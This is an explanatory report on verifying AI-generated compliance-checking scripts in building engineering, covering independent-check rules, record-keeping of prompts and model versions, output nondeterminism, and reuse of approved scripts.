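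Huang and colleagues have not tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgments, and they present that as an open question. They draw on a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) of "cognitive forcing", which aims to reduce overreliance on AI through designs that make people think before they accept its advice. None of the experiments described here measured the effect of cognitive forcing on people checking an engineering script.

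*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when people commit to an answer first. Members of the US public and West Point cadets made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if wrong advice contradicted the person's first answer and led them to switch. The rate was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the cadets.

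Both figures are far below the 65 percent of wrong instructions that the students followed in the first flight experiment. The tasks and the ways of counting also differed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to recording a first answer. The measure can't be calculated for people who didn't record a first answer, and it leaves out anyone whose first answer was the same wrong answer that the AI gave. An analyst who makes the same error as the AI won't discover it by recording an estimate.

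A specific estimate is probably much more useful than a vague one. An analyst who writes "the ramps should be fine" has recorded the answer that a faulty script is most likely to print. Ferman and Finamor's result suggests that seeing this answer confirmed would make the analyst less likely to look further. A more useful note for the clinic might read: "Six ramps. The one at the side entrance rises 0.6 m over 6.3 m, or 1:10.5, so the script should flag it." The line "All ramps compliant" would contradict this note, and so would a report that listed only five ramps. For the floor beam, an estimate of "about 28 mm, too flexible" would expose all three faulty scripts.

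Huang and colleagues warn that a person's first error can become an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. They also warn that compulsory checks can become a ritual or lead people to reject good advice. The analyst who believes the limit is 1:10 would write in the note that the ramp at the side entrance complies. If the script used the correct limit and flagged the ramp, the analyst might dismiss the flag as a false alarm. Copying the limit and its section number from the published standard into the note would give the analyst a chance to notice the mistake before running the script.

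## Engineering rules on who may check a design

An analyst who copies the limit from the standard into a note is still checking alone. Checking alone would not be enough for the design of a US nuclear plant, however careful the analyst was. It can be enough in British Columbia for simple, low-risk work, but not for most structural designs.

### Rules that require another person

*10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* is the federal quality-assurance regulation for US nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Its Criterion III, on design control, requires designs to be checked by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may come from the same organization. Acceptable methods include a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, and a suitable test programme.

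Designers can recheck their own work, but this never satisfies the regulation. The rule on checkers requires the same independence for critical and minor parts, so a colleague from the same office may check either. A junior colleague may hesitate to contradict a senior designer. Another part of the appendix, as CustomsMobile prints it, requires people who do quality-assurance work to have sufficient authority.

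According to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*, bridge failures around the world led the UK government in the 1970s to require independent technical approval for nearly all road-related structures. Developers and designers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland submit certificates for both the design and the check. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025) covers the approval process and sets rules for categorising structures. A newer version has replaced it, so engineers need to look up a structure's category and the required check in the current version.

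### When British Columbia accepts a self-check

The bylaws of Engineers and Geoscientists BC, which licenses engineers in British Columbia, require engineers to make sure their work has had a documented check before they issue it to anyone else. The check must follow a written procedure that suits the level of risk. The organization's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Checks of Engineering and Geoscience Work* (2023) explains that the checker can be a qualified outsider, a colleague involved in the work, or the engineer who did it.

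An engineer may not rely on a self-check alone if the work is complex, uses "innovative rather than established methods", or is a structural design that needs an independent review. The same applies if the engineer considers a bad result too likely or too serious for a self-check to be enough. Some firms and some of the regulator's other guidelines also rule it out. Where a self-check is acceptable, the engineer may not skip it for lack of time or money, or because they expect the client or a permit office to review the work later.

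It is debatable whether an AI-generated script counts as an innovative method. Comparing a ramp's slope with 1:12 is well established, but having an AI write the comparison is new. The guide recommends validating design software by running a known calculation, such as a textbook exercise, or by comparing its output with a hand calculation. An engineer who has done this with a short ramp script can fairly argue that the method is no longer innovative. That argument is much weaker for a long, untested script.

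The regulator has since issued a fourth edition of this guide, so engineers in the province should confirm these conditions in the newer text.

High-risk work needs an independent review as well as a check. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Risk Assessments* (2026) defines two types of independent review. In a Type 1 review, the reviewer works for the same firm as the engineer responsible for the work. In a Type 2 review, the reviewer works for a different firm or alone. In both types, the reviewer must be a suitably qualified and experienced licensed professional who has had no part in the work, and must finish the review before anyone relies on the work. The required independence therefore rises with risk, from checking one's own work, to review by a colleague, to review by someone outside the firm.

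Engineers choose the level by assessing the risk before they start. The guide's sample method scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. In one of its examples, a very rare earthquake that destroys a building is improbable (1) but catastrophic (5), and a smaller earthquake is more likely (3) but does moderate harm (3). The scores are

1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 3 = 9

and both count as moderate risk. The building's structural design needs an independent review anyway. The guide explains that these scores assume a design without errors or omissions, and the purpose of the review is to find them. The only exceptions are for some one- and two-family houses.

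An engineer who scores the risk of a generated ramp check should allow for the script wrongly printing "All ramps compliant", because the guide tells engineers to consider how errors in their work could create hazards. The same assumption, that the work is right, could mislead the engineer here. The check would look low-risk because a correct script is very unlikely to pass a dangerous ramp.

### An ethics case about AI

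The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the society's code of ethics to particular situations. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), the board considered an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who used AI for two tasks. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and had relied on a mentor, who had recently retired, to review drafts.

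Engineer A first had an AI model draft a report on a groundwater contaminant. The engineer checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied wording and made small changes to the text. Engineer A then used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

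The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had reviewed the text thoroughly, but had not cited the necessary technical sources and had uploaded the client's information without permission. An analyst who pastes a client's building model into a public AI product risks the same breach of confidentiality.

The ethical violation was sealing the plans without maintaining "responsible charge", not the use of AI in itself. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering from conception to completion. Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not qualify.

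The board did not fault Engineer A for working without a second engineer. It accepted the engineer's own check of the report because the engineer had compared the text with outside sources, but it criticized the review of the plans as superficial. It also compared AI with an engineering intern. With either, the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it, which requires being able to recognize a bad answer. The board cited an earlier case about a CD-ROM advertised as letting people who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. It had ruled that an engineer with no relevant experience could not ethically offer design services by relying on that CD-ROM.

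The opinion is not entirely consistent on disclosure. In the discussion, the board argues that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit, but it concludes that Engineer A had no obligation to disclose it unless the contract required it. The board still encourages engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

### What regulators added in 2025 and 2026

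Alberta's regulator, APEGA, reminded licensed professionals in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their existing ethical and professional obligations continue when they use AI. In November 2025, Ontario's regulator reissued Engineers and Geoscientists BC's advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) and told its own members to apply Ontario's laws and code of ethics instead of those cited in the advisory.

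PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from Newfoundland and Labrador, is the most detailed of the new documents. It tells engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, see how its results respond to changed inputs, and look for cases where it fails. When the tool generates a script, engineers need to run these tests on the script itself, because an AI model that wrote a correct beam script last month may still put the wrong load into today's.

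PEGNL also requires engineers to verify AI outputs independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment". The engineers who used the AI may do this themselves, so "independently" seems to mean independently of the AI, not of the engineer. Judgment alone also appears to be enough, so an engineer who saw a deflection of 7 mm for the 6-metre floor beam and judged it reasonable would have met this requirement and missed the error. Other parts of the guideline are stricter. Most AI models do not let users inspect their internal logic, and their outputs need "independent review" before anyone relies on them, though PEGNL does not specify who must do the review. High-risk work such as structural design also needs safeguards, for example manual checks or mandatory professional approval.

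British Columbia's 2026 risk guide warns that engineers should not rely on AI outputs where safety is at stake unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" behind them. A practical reading is that the engineer must understand which quantities the script takes, what it does with them and which limit it applies. A literal reading would rule out almost all such uses, since nobody can fully trace why a model wrote a particular line. Under the practical reading, an engineer who cannot read Python could check a ramp script by working through several ramps by hand, but would find the standard hard to meet for a long structural analysis.

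### Law, bylaws and advice

These texts do not have equal force:

| Text | Force | Can a self-check be the only check? |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix B, Criterion III | Federal regulation | No |
| British Columbia's bylaws | Binding on the province's licensed engineers | Not for work that needs an independent review |
| British Columbia's guides | The regulator's interpretation of the bylaws | Yes, for some simple, low-risk work |
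| PEGNL's AI guideline | Guidance, but ignoring it could lead to discipline | Apparently, if it is independent of the AI |
| NSPE's Case 24-2 | An opinion on a professional society's code | Accepted for the report |

In practice, duty and advice are less distinct than they appear in the table. Engineers in British Columbia may depart from a guide for sound technical or ethical reasons, provided they record those reasons and still meet the intent of the bylaws. But the regulator can use the guides as evidence in disciplinary proceedings. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the committee that handles complaints will consider what an engineer did to verify an AI's output. An engineer who ignores the advice therefore needs a good explanation if something goes wrong.

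British Columbia's duty to assess risk predates the newest guide. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Bylaw Amendment Summary* (2026), the May amendment gathered existing requirements into one section and added none.

### Whether the prompt writer is the designer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a script to check the floor beam's size, runs it and signs the result. As in the earlier example, the script misreads the floor load, so it calculates a deflection of 7.0 mm instead of 28.1 mm and passes the beam.

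The engineer might argue that the AI did the design, so the engineer can act as the independent checker. Criterion III slightly supports this argument because it excludes people who "performed" the design. The argument is weaker under the regulation on storing spent nuclear fuel, which, as FindLaw prints it, excludes those who were "responsible for the original design". An engineer who signs a calculation is responsible for it even if an AI did the arithmetic.

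The NSPE case also counts against treating the prompt writer as an independent checker. Under the society's code, engineers may sign only documents prepared under their direction and control, so an engineer who did not direct the work should not have signed it. An engineer who did direct it, by choosing the loads, the supports and the limit, is the designer, and any check by the same person is a self-check.

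The clinic's ramps are a different case, because the script tests a design that already exists. If an architect designed the ramps, an engineer who had no part in the design can check them with a generated script, much as Criterion III allows a checker to use an alternative calculation. Having an AI write the script does not make the check independent if the engineer designed the ramps.

British Columbia's bylaws require documented checks of assessments and software outputs as well as designs, so the outside engineer's report that the clinic's ramps comply needs its own check before the engineer sends it to the client.

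### Whether an AI model can be the checker

None of these texts clearly accepts a second AI model's check of the beam as a check by another party. Criterion III requires "individuals or groups", which in ordinary language means people. The British Columbia guide lists licensed professionals, trainees and "other parties who are appropriately qualified", and someone might argue that a very capable model is such a party. But the guide also makes checkers responsible for the quality of their checks, and a regulator cannot hold a model responsible. A model clearly cannot do an independent review, because the reviewer must be a licensed professional.

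A colleague could still use the second model as a checking method, but the colleague would be the checker and would have to understand the result well enough to defend it.

This limit applies however good the models are. A current model might check the beam more reliably than a tired engineer, so an office would be sensible to use one, but the office would still need the person the rules require.

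### What a second person has to examine

A colleague who looks only at the output can check little of the design. The US Department of Energy standard *Configuration Management* (2003) requires an independent verifier of a design change to confirm that the design inputs and constraints are correctly identified and that the analyses and calculations are complete and correct. British Columbia's list of what to check includes the requirements for the work, the input data, the calculations and the software outputs.

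None of these lists mentions prompts, but Criterion III, as the NRC (the US nuclear regulator) reproduces it, requires measures to ensure that regulatory requirements are "correctly translated" into specifications, drawings and procedures. A prompt that turns the ramp rule into an instruction for an AI does the same job as a specification, so there is a good argument for checking it too.

What the second person looks at determines which mistakes they can find. In the table, the ramp prompt contains the wrong limit of 1:10, and the beam prompt is correct but the script misuses the load:

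| What the second person examines | Beam script | Ramp script |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output | 7.0 mm appears to pass | "All ramps compliant" appears to be good news |
| The prompt and the script | Finds the wrong load, if they can follow the code | Finds that the script matches the prompt |
| The prompt and the published rule | Finds nothing wrong | Finds 1:10 instead of 1:12 |
| The rule and the drawings, with a fresh calculation | Gets 28.1 mm, which fails | Finds any ramp between 1:12 and 1:10 that they measure |

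The last row is the best choice for both jobs. Criterion III allows checking by alternative calculation, so a colleague could satisfy it by calculating the beam's deflection from the floor plan, without opening the script. The colleague should still look at the prompt and the script afterwards if the engineer plans to reuse them.

An independent review in British Columbia is less thorough in one respect, because the reviewer examines the documents qualitatively and does not necessarily repeat the calculations. If the documents show only a deflection and a pass result, the reviewer may have no reason to suspect the load. The regulator's definition calls for documents with "all relevant and material information", which for this beam should include the load per metre and how the engineer obtained it. The review does not replace the ordinary check of the calculation.

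### Who answers for a signed result

In British Columbia, the engineer who signs the work remains responsible for it even when others check it. The checkers are responsible only for the quality of their own checks. Engineers must therefore still check their own work and not rely on someone else to find the mistakes.

Engineers who use AI are still responsible for their results. PEGNL says they cannot blame software for those results or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. If the beam sags 28 mm, the engineer cannot answer a complaint by showing that the script reported 7 mm. Courts, not PEGNL, decide legal liability, including whether anyone has to pay for the repair.

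These professional rules don't cover a safety manager or student without an engineering licence, although other laws may apply. An engineer who signs that person's result takes on the same responsibility for it as for any other work.

### Engineers who work alone

The obvious objection to a second checker is that many engineers do not have one. Sole practitioners may use AI because they have nobody else to help them, as Engineer A did after the mentor retired. An outside engineer might need an hour to check a script that takes five minutes to generate, which would remove most of the benefit of using AI. At that rate, checking 200 results a year would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

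The British Columbia rules partly address this by grading work according to risk. A sole practitioner does not need a second person for every low-risk calculation, and repetitive work does not need a new risk assessment each time. The engineer can assess a category of work, such as comparing door widths with a published minimum, and define its limits, but cannot put everything the firm does into a single category.

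Reusing scripts also helps. If the 200 results come from 20 scripts that the engineer keeps unchanged, an outside engineer could examine each script once, in about 20 hours total. The engineer would still have to check the input data and results for each run. Asking the AI for a script again, even with the same prompt, can produce different code that the earlier check does not cover.

Sole practitioners still need an outsider to check some of their work. For most structural designs in British Columbia, they need a Type 2 review, because nobody else in the firm can do a Type 1 review. The planning template from the regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, lets sole practitioners omit the section on structural reviews only if they do no structural engineering. The nuclear regulation is stricter. A sole practitioner who designs a part covered by Criterion III needs another person to check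 it, however short the calculation is. Outside checking is expensive, but an engineer can include the cost in the fee. An engineer who cannot find or afford a reviewer should not take the job.

For other work, Engineers and Geoscientists BC allows sole practitioners to check their own work by "a different means of analysis at a later time". Running the same script again the next morning would meet the timing requirement but not the requirement for a different analysis. Calculating the beam's deflection by hand the next morning, starting from the floor plan, would meet both and reveal the wrong load. Before relying on a self-check, the engineer must ask whether other competent engineers would consider it sufficient for the same job.

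Using a different method or waiting a day before checking does not help an engineer who firmly but wrongly believes that the ramp limit is 1:10. Calling another engineer to ask "What is the steepest ramp allowed in a new building?" takes a few minutes and may be enough to correct the mistake. The risk guide encourages engineers to seek advice from others, but such a call is not an independent review and would not satisfy a rule that requires one.

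## Recording prompts, versions and results

A call to a colleague can correct the ramp limit today, but it won't help someone who opens the file two years later to find out why the clinic's ramps passed. The Houston students submitted a table of results with their final prompt and screenshots. That is a start, but it leaves out the corrections that led to the final prompt, and nobody can run a script from a screenshot.

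Another person needs the same script, building model and software to repeat a check. They can challenge the check only if they also have the rule and the evidence that led someone to accept the result.

### A record for the door-width check

In this illustrative record, the people, AI model, files and results are invented, but the rule is the real ADA requirement for clear width at doors.

| Item | Illustrative entry | What another person can do with it |
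|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2010 ADA Standards, section 404.2.3, full text copied on December 1, 2026. Clear width of at least 32 inches, from the stop to the face of the door when open 90 degrees | Compare the limit and the way of measuring with the published rule |
| Prompts | (1) "Check that every door is at least 32 inches wide." (2) "Use the clear width, not the overall width." (3) "List doors you can't measure instead of skipping them." AI's replies attached | See what the analyst asked for and which faults they corrected |
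| AI model | Example-4, version 2026-10-14, default settings, used December 1, 2026 | Look for known faults in that version |
| Script | door_width_3.py, exactly as run, with its hash | Run it again or read it |
| Software | Python 3.12.4, IfcOpenShell 0.8.0 | Rule out differences between computers |
| Building model | clinic.ifc, revision 14, copy saved with its hash | Run the script on the same doors |
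| Reference cases | Clear width 31.75 in: flagged. 32 in: passed. Overall width 33 in, clear width 31 in: flagged. No geometry: listed as unmeasured | Repeat the tests and add missing ones |
| Results | 700 doors: 662 passed, 30 flagged, 8 unmeasured. List attached with each door's ID, width and verdict | Count the doors and look up any of them |
| Hand checks | All 30 flagged doors, confirmed. All 8 unmeasured doors, of which 3 are too narrow. 20 passed doors of different types, confirmed. IDs and widths attached | Measure some of the same doors, or others |
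| Acceptance | R. Lee, who wrote the prompts, accepted the finding of 33 narrow doors on December 2. M. Osei worked out the limit separately from the standard | Ask the right person, and see which parts had an independent check |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the script changes the hash, so a colleague can use it to confirm that they have the version the analyst ran. The version of IfcOpenShell, a free library for reading IFC files, also belongs in the record because a script can behave differently or crash with another version. Madireddy and colleagues had this problem when the Python in Revit did not accept f-strings.

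The three prompts show why corrections matter. The first specifies the wrong width, and the third makes little sense by itself. From all three together, a reviewer can see that an earlier script skipped doors and know where to look for problems.

Most of this record takes little effort to keep, because the script can print the date, the software versions, the hashes and the list of doors each time it runs. The analyst has to write the entries on the rule, the hand checks and the acceptance.

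### The same prompt can produce a different script

The same prompt can produce different code each time because AI models generate text partly at random. An analyst who saves only the prompts may therefore be unable to reproduce the original script when someone asks for it.

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. In a set of 164 short problems, 48 percent had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. For about 40 percent of the short problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another failed them all. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero made the programs more alike but did not guarantee the same result.

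Newer models have replaced those versions of ChatGPT, and some are much more consistent on narrow tasks. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three runs. Its success rate stayed close to 96 percent, and for 33 of them it produced the same number of valid test cases each time.

Structural analysis has given less consistent results. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) described 20 building frames in words and asked language models for a script for each one ten times. For the solver OpenSees, 51 percent of GPT-5.2's scripts ran and 18 percent were correct. Gemini-3-Pro got 79 percent right, and all of its scripts that ran were correct. A purpose-built system of several AI agents reached 98 percent.

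GPT-5.2 did best on a frame that it solved in six of its ten attempts. If an analyst and a reviewer each generated a script for this frame from the same prompt, the chance that one would be right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

The reviewer might then reject a correct analysis, or approve an incorrect one, after looking at a script that the analyst never ran.

Results from the same description can differ greatly between runs. One test building in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) had an atrium three bays wide. In one run, GPT-5.4 left all five bays of that row open. In another, it got part of the atrium right but left floor slabs out of some bays. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini-3.1 Pro produced a correct model in ten attempts at each of ten buildings, although many of their scripts failed because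 they did not follow the strict file format of the analysis program SAP2000. A purpose-built system averaged 90 percent, so the same description still gave a wrong result about one time in ten.

Scripts can also differ because the prompt leaves a choice open. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six AI models analyze 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick to calculate how often departments reappointed people and determine whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 runs.

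The output files almost always had the right structure, but the estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction. In most runs it was not statistically significant, though a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. Much of the variation came from data preparation, such as how a script sorted the records or handled a missing department name. Two scripts from the same prompt may similarly differ in how they handle a door with no stored width.

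Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results. For a building check, this is a good way to find out what the prompt left unclear. It can't replace the saved script, because an analyst who generates five scripts still has to record which one produced the accepted verdicts.

### Hosted models change and disappear

Most analysts use AI models that the provider hosts and can change. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) warns that providers may update a model without revealing every change, so the same code and settings can give slightly different results later.

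Companies also withdraw models, often at short notice compared with the life of a building. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company announced on November 18, 2025 that it would remove a version of GPT-4o from its API on February 17, 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation service that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would be retired on that date.

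A record should give the full version name. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether the name "gpt-5-mini" will still work after the dated version "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" shuts down, and which model it will then refer to. An analyst who recorded only the short name could not tell later which version generated the script. The dated version of GPT-5 in the same discussion is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name.

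Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make them available again someday. Even then, a restored model given the same prompt could write a different script.

The saved script doesn't have this problem. A colleague with door_width_3.py, revision 14 of the clinic model and the right software should get the same 30 flags years from now, provided the script doesn't call an AI model when it runs. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) likewise reports that anyone can repeat its analysis of the saved AI responses and get exactly the same numbers, but nobody can repeat the step that generated the responses, partly because the provider may have withdrawn the models.

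### Scripts that a person approves and reuses

An office can reuse a script it has saved. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) describes a Revit add-in built for this. A designer types a request, and an AI model looks for a matching rule in a store of approved checks. If it finds one, the add-in runs the stored code. Otherwise the AI writes new code, with up to three attempts to get it to compile (turn into a program that can run). The designer reviews the results, and if they approve, the add-in stores the code for later projects.

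The researchers requested each of six stored rules in five different wordings, and the AI chose the right rule all 30 times. The stored code flagged 134 of 182 windows as needing protection against falls, and a manual check against window schedules confirmed every result.

New code was less reliable. The researchers requested each of four new rules five times, using a Gemini 3 Pro model in January 2026:

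| New rule | Correct | Ran but gave wrong results | Never compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam span-to-depth ratio | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum door width | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bathroom doors clear of furniture and fixtures | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 14 | 5 | 1 |

Five of the 19 scripts that compiled (26 percent) were silent failures. Only the designer's review can keep such a script out of the store.

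The review has to include elements that break the rule. In the building that Alnuzha and Bloch used for the door-swing test, every bathroom door opened outward, so a script that passed every door would have counted as correct. They later ran each successful script on another building and report that the results matched a manual check, but give no figures. They also suggest deliberately creating violations in a test model, which would show whether a script detects them.

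The researchers' door-width check shows how a reviewer can approve a script for the wrong rule. The request was to check that all doors "have minimum width of 32 inches", and the script flagged 23 of 165 doors. The researchers confirmed this result by comparing the doors' data with the same limit. But the request did not mention clear width. If the script reads the overall width, it will pass a 33-inch door with a clear width of 31 inches, and a manual check of the same property will give the same result.

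The add-in labels each new rule "AI_UserApproved" and adds the date. The label distinguishes the rule from those based on official codes but doesn't show who approved it or what tests they ran. Designers can also change a stored rule's limit before running it, for example to apply a stricter company standard. Each project's record therefore needs both the rule's name and the limit used in that run.

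### Reuse on an unfamiliar building

A script that works on one building may fail on the next because designers name and model things differently. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) measured this with 16 rules and 12 building models. An AI agent based on GLM-4.7 wrote a checking function for each rule and could test it on four of the buildings. The researchers tried each function on another four and gave the agent general feedback. They kept the last four for a final test.

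They scored each function with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged elements that really break the rule) with recall (the share of violations that the function flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect function scores 1, and a function that finds no real violations in buildings that have some scores 0. These are the average scores:

| Type of rule | Buildings used for writing | Buildings used for feedback | Unseen buildings |
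|---|---|---|---|
| Simple properties, such as slab thickness | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Relationships between elements | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Extra geometry, such as clear space at doors | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All 16 rules | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Scores for the simplest rules fell the most on unseen buildings. The slab-thickness function scored 1.00 on the first two groups and 0.00 on the last, where it missed all three violations. One cause was a building model that stored the thickness under the German word "Dicke". Another function checked that large rooms had at least two doors. It relied on links between rooms and doors that some models lack, and it found only 4 of 25 violations in the unseen buildings.

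Four functions got perfect scores on the unseen buildings, including one that checks whether doors and windows are on the same floor as their walls. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that reuse is practical when building models store the necessary information consistently. The reference verdicts came from the commercial program Solibri, which may interpret some rules differently. A stronger AI model would probably write better functions, but no model can account for every name that a future designer will give to a property.

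An office that reuses a script should test it again in each new building model by planting a few violations and counting the elements it measures. Planting one slab that was too thin would have exposed the problem with the slab check. The record should list the buildings the script has been tested on, because "approved" may mean only that it worked on one.

### One mistake on every project

Reusing a script changes how errors are distributed across projects. Suppose an office checks door widths on 40 projects, and each newly generated script has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault. If the office generates a new script for each project and the faults are unrelated, an average of four projects get a faulty check. If it generates one script and reuses it, the average is still four, but there is a 90 percent chance that no project is affected and a 10 percent chance that all 40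 are.

An office has time to examine a stored script properly. Reviewing 40 scripts for half an hour each takes 20 hours. In five of those hours, a colleague could read the rule, plant violations and test unusual doors for a single script. If this reduced the chance of a serious fault to 2 percent, the average number of affected projects would fall to 0.8. Years of use without complaint could still make the script look safer than it is, because people rarely complain about a missed violation.

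Alnuzha and Bloch recognize that the shared store can spread faulty logic, and they rely on the designer's approval to prevent this. In their system, the designer who approves a rule may also have requested it, in which case the approval is a self-check. Before a script goes into a shared store, a second person should work out the rule from the published text, because every later user will inherit the first analyst's reading of it.

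### The surveyors' standard

Surveying has the nearest professional example of detailed record-keeping duties. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which took effect on March 9, 2026. The standard applies worldwide to RICS members and RICS-regulated firms when an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, for example by recommending which part of a building to inspect.

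Before using such a system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. It must also keep a register of its AI systems, with the purpose of each, the date of first use and the date of the next review. Staff must update a separate register of risks, such as wrong outputs, at least every quarter. If the firm buys a system, it must record how far that system has been tested in practice.

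For a door-width check, the most useful duty is the surveyor's written decision on whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose. The decision must include the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and how they affect the result. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise it and accept responsibility for using the output. For the clinic, the surveyor would record there that eight doors had no usable geometry and that someone measured them by hand.

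Firms that produce many outputs don't have to write a decision on each one, but they must check random samples at regular intervals. A small random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a few outputs, as the clinic's doors showed.

The standard does not require firms to keep prompts, scripts or building models, and the register has no entry for the AI model's version. A firm could comply with the standard and still be unable to repeat its check. Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, describes the standard as a conduct standard that sets requirements without technical detail. Surveyors who use generated scripts can add the missing items to the written decision.

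### A complete record of a wrong check

A record makes an error traceable, but it does not show that the result is right. The analyst who believes in the 1:10 limit could keep a careful record of the ramp check, including the prompts, the script, its hash, the building model and two reference cases, a 1:9 ramp that the script flagged and a 1:11 ramp that it passed. A colleague who reran everything would get identical results even though the clinic's ramp is too steep.

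Copying the rule's exact text into the record lets the colleague notice the error, but only if they read the text. If the analyst typed the limit from memory, the record repeats the misreading. Entries can also be false, so a list of 20 door IDs with measured widths is better than "checked 20 doors by hand", because the colleague can remeasure a few.

The record is most useful after someone finds the mistake. If the office used the same script on six other buildings, it can find all six by searching its records for the script's hash, then measure their ramps again. Without those records, it would have to rely on people remembering which projects they had checked and how.
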